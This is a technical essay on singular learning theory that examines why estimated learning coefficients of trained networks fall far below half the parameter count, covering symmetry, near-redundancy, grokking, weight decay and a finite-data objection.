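Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the network's function but can make sampling much harder. Dividing the incoming weights by α and multiplying the outgoing ones by α raises the curvature along the incoming weights by α² and lowers it along the outgoing weights by the same factor. The ratio between them changes by α⁴, or 10,000 for α = 10. The steep directions then require a tiny step size, so the sampler needs an enormous number of steps to explore the shallow ones. Furman and Lau rescaled a layer by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and found λ̂ unchanged, but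 only after giving each group of weights its own step size, worked out from the known α. An adaptive sampler has to learn these step sizes and apply them to the noise as well as the drift, as Furman and Lau's update does. The later version that Lau and colleagues print scales only the drift, which would sample from the wrong density. The spring also pulls differently on rescaled copies of the same network, because it measures distance in the raw weights.

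The rank J needs a cutoff because computed singular values are almost never exactly zero, and choosing the cutoff by eye can change J substantially. For the behavioural loss with unit noise, the curvatures h are the eigenvalues of JacᵀJac averaged over the data, where Jac is the Jacobian matrix for one input. In the sampler, a direction affects λ̂ mainly when h exceeds γ/(nβ), which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for γ = 1, so this is a natural cutoff. A better method avoids the cutoff by replacing J/2 with the sum of ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) over all the eigenvalues. Any excess of λ̂ over this sum comes from growth in the loss that the quadratic approximation misses, or from sampling error.

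Finding all the eigenvalues is feasible for the running example but not for a whole language model. One can instead restrict the procedure to a block of weights and hold the others fixed, as Hitchcock and Hoogland do when they sample a single attention head. P, g, J and λ̂ must then all refer to that block. In GPT-2 small, one head's query–key pair has 98,304 parameters, which a large linear-algebra routine can handle. The block coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole network, because freezing the other weights removes any redundancy that a block shares with them.

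## Which redundancy dominates in trained networks

Trained networks tend to have an estimated learning coefficient λ̂ far below P/2, and exact symmetries explain little of the gap. Much of it comes from near-redundancy, meaning parameter directions that change the loss, but too little to matter with the available data or at the sampler's temperature. Researchers still dispute how much comes from exact singular points.

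### Estimates in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ̂ through the training of two models in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One is a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. In both, λ̂ rises in some stages of training and falls in others, and most stages coincide with a change in what the model computes. The language model first learns which tokens tend to follow each other, then learns common longer phrases, and then builds induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

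The temperature makes it almost meaningless to compare such a λ̂ with P/2, which is about 1.5 million for the language model. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, because a larger nβ needs smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains. With m = 100, nβ is 21.7. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, a λ̂ of 1.5 million would require the loss to rise by about 69,000 nats per token on average. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so even if sampling reduced the network to uniform guessing, λ̂ would be at most about 235.

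The spring has a similar effect. With γ = 100, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of γ/(nβ) = 4.6 to contribute half of its full 1/2. At the settings of the previous section (γ = 1 and nβ = 72,400), a curvature of 0.000014 is enough. If we sampled the running example with three dead units at the language model's settings, and each of its 255 quadratic directions had curvature 0.2, each direction would contribute 0.021 and λ̂ would be about 5, although λ is 127.5.

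For the regression model, the listed step size and gradient weight imply that nβ and γ are both about 67, so a direction needs a curvature of 1 to contribute half its maximum to the estimate. The curves are so useful for comparing checkpoints of one model, because the settings stay fixed, but not for working out how much of the shortfall from P/2 comes from each kind of redundancy. Most of that shortfall is near-redundancy at the chosen temperature, whatever the exact λ is.

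### A reinforcement-learning agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) gives the clearest published numbers for a change during training. It extends Watanabe's free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret (the best achievable average return minus the agent's). The agent is a convolutional network that moves a mouse through an 11 × 11 grid toward a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of the training episodes and in a random position in the rest.

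The agent goes through three policies during training. It first moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Then it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on a shortest path there. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. The table gives the mean of λ̂ over 25 independent runs.

| Policy | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 |
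| Toward the corner | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| Toward the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The network modifies a standard design whose 15 convolutional layers alone have about 98,000 weights. If the modified network is similar in size, even the largest λ̂ is under 1% of P/2.

Symmetry cannot explain the twelvefold rise. The network has the same rescalings in all three phases, so they subtract the same g/2 from each value, provided that the orbits keep their full dimension. Likewise, all attention heads of a given width in one transformer have the same number of symmetry dimensions, yet Wang and colleagues used coefficients restricted to parts of the network to detect heads taking on different roles during training, as Elliott and colleagues describe.

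In the last phase, λ̂ falls gradually in every run while the policy hardly changes. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a move toward simpler representations of the same policy. A less interesting possible explanation is that the network's scores keep growing after the behaviour has settled. This can happen if the network turns scores into action probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, because a perfectly deterministic policy would need infinite scores. If the best action leads the alternative by 5 units of score, the probability of a mistake is 0.67%, and at a lead of 8 it is 0.034%. The curvature of the regret along the lead is roughly proportional to this probability, so it drops by a factor of about 20. A direction with nβh = 2γ before the change would contribute 0.33 to λ̂, and afterwards only 0.045, although the policy would look the same.

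### Symmetries are few, but they are not irrelevant

Large networks have too few symmetries for symmetry to be the main explanation. In GPT-2 small, the symmetry count was 1.08% of the parameter count. Another argument against symmetry is that symmetries don't change during training. This needs a qualification, because the symmetry group stays the same but the orbit can grow.

Hoogland and colleagues note that deep linear networks learn their target one component at a time, so the rank of the product of their weight matrices goes up in steps. For the product of 4 × 2 matrices with a rank-2 target, P/2 is 8, and the balanced parameter at each step has these values.

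| Components learned | λ | Shortfall from P/2 | Part due to symmetry, g/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The coefficients here are computed with the behavioural loss. As the network learns, λ rises from 3.5 to 6 even though the symmetry orbit grows. If symmetry were the only redundancy, λ would equal P/2 − g/2 and fall from 8 to 6. It rises because the network leaves the singular points at low rank, and the rise looks much like the staircase in the reinforcement-learning agent.

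Moving along a symmetry orbit can also change λ̂ without changing λ. Take two weights a and b with loss gap ½(ab − 1)². The curvature across the optimal curve is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both points lie on the same orbit and have λ = 1/2, but with the language model's settings, this direction contributes 0.15 to λ̂ at the first point and 0.48 at the second. Weight decay moves the weights toward a = b = 1, where the curvature is lowest. A slow fall in λ̂ late in training could therefore come from drift along a symmetry orbit, with no change in the function. Balancing the units before sampling would test for this.

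### Grokking

A network groks when it fits its training data early, generalises poorly for a long time, and then improves abruptly on new data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector of length p, so the input has 2p entries and the output has p. The networks have one hidden layer of K units with activation z² and no biases.

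Cullen and colleagues repeat their main run, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reaches its maximum almost at once. λ̂, computed from the training data alone, rises to a peak and then falls while test accuracy rises sharply. They conclude that training moves from a memorising region with a high coefficient to a generalising region with a lower one.

The measured fall is suggestive, but their formulas don't predict it. For the generalising solution they derive

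λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

which is 80,896 here. Since P/2 is 81,408, the formula subtracts only 1/2 per unit, for its rescaling. For the memorising solution they give a range from p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2, or 2,782.5 to 27,136. The memorising coefficient is therefore the lower of the two, the reverse of what the argument needs. The reason is that the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two numbers describe different models.

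Cullen and colleagues allow for a solution that uses only some of the units, in which case the number of distinct active units replaces K. To get below 27,136, the generalising network would have to use at most 343 units. But they find that the final λ̂ grows in proportion to the width, which they take as evidence that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare units.

The data lower the coefficient as well. There are only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, each with 53 outputs. The loss ignores the mean of each output, so the Jacobian's rank is at most 148,824, but the formula assumes a rank of 161,792. If the rank is constant nearby, λ is at most 74,412 when the training set contains every input and 37,180 when it contains half of them. With half, λ would stop growing once the network had about 470 units. The formula is valid if the loss can distinguish all the quadratic functions that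 the network can compute, which it can't do with one-hot inputs.

The fall in λ̂ has several possible causes. A unit that drops out lowers λ by up to 79, while a rescaling lowers it by only 1/2. The rescalings were there from the start, so they cannot cause the fall. Measuring J at the peak and at the end would show whether units drop out or only come to have a small effect on the loss.

In the same experiment, Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace follows λ̂ until the network generalises, then rises while λ̂ keeps falling to a plateau. Concentrating curvature in fewer directions can produce this pattern. If 100 directions of curvature 1 are replaced by 50 of curvature 3, the trace rises from 100 to 150, while their contribution to λ̂ falls from 50 to 25 at a low enough temperature. A measure of flatness based on the trace would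 therefore wrongly indicate that complexity increases after the network generalises.

### Does training lead to singular points?

There are good reasons to expect training to approach singular points, though the mechanisms differ in strength.

The first reason is that gradient descent cannot leave symmetric points. At such a point, the network's output doesn't change to first order along a direction that the symmetry reverses, so the gradient along that direction is zero (see the section on discrete symmetries). Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients and never separate. A tanh unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero never moves. Batch noise doesn't change this, because the argument holds for the loss on each batch. But the argument doesn't show that training reaches such points.

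Training from small initial weights brings units close to one another. Near zero, tanh(b·x) is approximately b·x, so the gradient for the incoming weights of unit i is proportional to a_i·E[r·x], where a_i is its outgoing weight and r is the network's current error. Because the vector E[r·x] is the same for all units, their incoming weights start by growing along a single line, an effect known as condensation. The units may separate later, when the remaining error depends on higher powers of the inputs. Condensed units lower λ less than inactive ones. In the running example, a duplicated unit lowered λ by at most 3.5, compared with 5 for a unit with zero outgoing weights.

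Weight decay is the more direct route to exact low rank. Add the penalty (ρ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss ‖A·Bᵀ − C‖². For a product with singular values s_i, the cheapest factors are balanced and cost ρ·Σs_i. If the target has singular values c_i, each s_i then minimises

(s_i − c_i)² + ρ·s_i,

which gives s_i = c_i − ρ/2 if this is positive and zero otherwise. So weight decay removes every component weaker than ρ/2, and both factors are exactly zero in the spare channels. For a pair of matrices the size of a GPT-2 small head, removing half of the 64 components lowers the coefficient of the behavioural loss from 47,104 to 35,712.

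Weight decay removes these components only if ρ is large enough. Cullen and colleagues use a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with this scaling of the loss. With a million data points and unit noise, singular values well below 1/√n = 0.001 are not reliably detectable. Components with singular values between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.001, a range spanning a factor of 200, survive weight decay but make almost no difference to the loss, so they are nearly but not exactly redundant.

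Training time also limits how far weight decay shrinks unused weights. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, plain gradient descent takes 10⁹ steps to shrink an unused weight by a factor of e. An optimiser such as Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so if the penalty is part of the gradient, it can move an unused weight by up to 10⁻⁴ per step and take it from 0.1 to near zero in about 1,000 steps. The same weight decay setting can therefore make units truly inactive with one optimiser and leave them almost untouched with another.

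Gradient noise also pushes weights toward symmetric points. The earlier linear unit, with output w²x and target ax, shows this when its inputs have mean square 1 and its labels have unit noise. Near w = 0, a step on one example multiplies w by 1 + 2η·x·y, where η is the learning rate and y is the label. This factor exceeds 1 on average, but its logarithm can have a negative mean, and then w shrinks toward zero even though a small nonzero w would reduce the loss. For a = 0.05, this happens when η is above about 0.05. With batches of 128 examples, averaging reduces the noise so much that the logarithm has a positive mean at every learning rate, and w moves away from zero. Noise can therefore remove weak features in small-batch training, but is much less likely to do so with large batches.

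The direct evidence is weaker than these arguments. The Jacobian ranks that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured on MNIST fell during training, which is consistent with the parameters approaching singular points, although part of the fall may be due to numerical error. The late declines of λ̂ in the grid agent and the grokking network are also consistent with this, but near-redundancy could also explain each of them.

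### The finite-data objection

Some critics hold that exact singularities matter little at any realistic data size. Dmitry Vaintrob argues this in an online post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). A second post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, works through an example. It is almost certainly also by Vaintrob, since it develops the same argument and a commenter calls its author Dmitry. Both posts dispute that λ̂ reflects the geometry of a singularity, but not that it is a useful measure of complexity.

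The example is a tanh network with one input, 128 hidden units and no biases, for a total of 256 parameters. The target is zero and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The post gives the learning coefficient λ as exactly 64, on the grounds that the network outputs zero whenever all 128 outgoing weights are zero, and that nothing at the origin lowers λ further.

The next step is to expand the network's output f in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The loss gap is then half the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is odd, only odd degrees k appear. The function tanh z is infinite at z = iπ/2, and the distance of this point from the real line determines how quickly the coefficients shrink. For incoming weights between −1 and 1, the range in the post's plot of the coefficients, the squared coefficients fall roughly like exp(−π√k).

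With n data points, a degree has no visible effect on the loss if its squared coefficient is well below 1/n. Each visible degree adds at most 1/2 to λ̂. Ignoring constant factors, this gives the following limits.

| n | Visible odd degrees | Limit on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4 | 2 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁹ | 22 | 11 |
| 10¹² | 39 | 19.5 |

Reaching 64 takes 128 visible degrees, which requires about 6 × 10²¹ data points. The post therefore concludes that λ̂ stays far below the exact coefficient at any realistic data size, and that it grows like (log n)² instead of settling at a constant. The free energy would then grow like (log n)³. The author reports that λ̂ followed the quadratic curve in a sampling experiment on the network, but warns that sampling at low temperature is delicate and that the measurement could be flawed.

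### What survives the correction

The value 64 is wrong. A reply to the post pointed out that published bounds are much lower, and Aoyagi's exact formula, which an earlier section checked with a scaling argument, gives 5.65 for this network. The activation is tanh in both cases, and the global coefficient is 5.65 on any box with the origin in its interior, because such a box contains the most degenerate region. The mistake is the claim that the singularity adds nothing. The value 64 is half the codimension of the set where the outgoing weights vanish, which is only an upper bound on λ. The author accepted the correction, which he said Watanabe had also emailed him, but maintained that the basic problem remained.

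Suppose J odd degrees are visible. The outgoing weights then have to cancel J combinations, which contributes J/2 to λ̂. The network can also reduce the loss by shrinking its incoming weights, but by the scaling argument from the section on crossings and cusps, this helps only when J² exceeds 128. So λ̂ rises like J/2 until about 11 degrees are visible, then levels off near 5.65.

By the counting in the table, 12 odd degrees are visible at n = 3.5 million, compared with 6 × 10²¹ data points for the incorrect value. λ̂ could not reach the exact coefficient any earlier, since this limit assumes that every visible degree counts in full. Expanding tanh(bx) in polynomials of the incoming weight b gives a tighter limit. If the incoming weights lie between −1 and 1 and the outgoing weights are of order 1, λ̂ is at most about 3.6 at n = 1,000,000, and the plateau starts beyond a few hundred million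 data points. With a wider range of incoming weights, the plateau would start at a smaller n.

Even in a network with 256 parameters, λ̂ is below λ with a million data points. But the gap is a modest factor rather than a factor of more than ten, and large datasets can reach the singularity's value. The objection gets stronger as the network gets wider. The exact coefficient grows like √H/2 for H units, and seeing √H odd degrees takes at least about exp(4.4·H^(1/4)) data points. For 10,000 units, λ is 50 and the required n is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The post's original claim amounted to a requirement of exp(4.4·√H) data points.

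The argument also depends on the activation. Another exchange under the post concerns a linear network with one hidden layer, whose λ does not depend on the width. The author agrees that λ is much lower there and says the same of activations whose power series skip many degrees. By contrast, ReLU's squared Hermite coefficients fall only like k^(−5/2), so with a million data points the degrees up to about 250 are visible, compared with 19 for tanh. The post itself notes that non-smooth activations have less extreme spectra.

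Vaintrob also exempts two kinds of model from the criticism: models with about 20 parameters, and linear or shallow quadratic networks trained on highly symmetric tasks. The modular-addition network of Cullen and colleagues is a shallow quadratic network, so it may belong to the second kind. But Vaintrob's own analysis of that task suggests otherwise. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes a mean-field analysis, which treats the units as independent draws from a common distribution. It finds a fixed number of degrees of freedom per unit, given by a numerical integral whose value need not be rational, whereas an exact λ is always rational. Both theories predict that λ̂ grows in proportion to the width, so the straight lines that Cullen and colleagues found don't distinguish between them. The slope might, since their formula requires it to be 79 per unit at p = 53.

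### Near-redundancy without a gap

Vaintrob's other main point is that a small error in the model of the target generally removes exact singularity. This is true for a matrix product, since tiny extra singular values are enough to restore the full-rank coefficient.

Low rank and duplicated units depend on exact equalities, which any small change to the target destroys, whereas a dead ReLU unit depends on an inequality, which survives small changes. With the behavioural loss, a network with three dead units keeps λ = 127.5 throughout an open region of parameter space. Redundancies that depend on the data are therefore the most robust of the exact ones, as long as the data stay the same.

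In practice, the effect of low rank depends on whether the singular values have a clear gap between large and negligible ones. Vaintrob says that most singular values of weight matrices in real networks approximately follow a power law, i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, which has no such gap. For example, a head with d = 768 and k = 64 might have singular values 0.1·i^(−1/2), the smallest of which is 0.0125. If we count the values above 1/√n as visible and treat the others as zero, the formula for matrix products gives these coefficients.

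| n | Visible singular values | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 16 | 29,920 |
| 3,200 | 32 | 35,712 |
| 4,800 | 48 | 41,440 |
| 6,400 | 64 | 47,104 |

The count is crude, and noise across a matrix of this size would delay each step to a larger n. But whatever the exact thresholds, λ̂ would climb steadily with n, without leveling off at the value for any particular rank. The exact λ stays at 47,104, the value that symmetry alone gives. Symmetry lowers λ̂ by 2,048 from P/2 at every n. Near-redundancy lowers it by a further 17,184 at n = 1,600, and by nothing once all 64 values are visible.

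A sampled estimate λ̂ can show whether the small singular values are exactly zero or follow a power law. In the first case, λ̂ settles at the coefficient for the resulting rank as nβ grows. In the second, it keeps rising until the sampler resolves the smallest singular value. Thousands of directions contribute to this rise, so it should be far easier to see than the logarithmic drift that a multiplicity above 1 produces.
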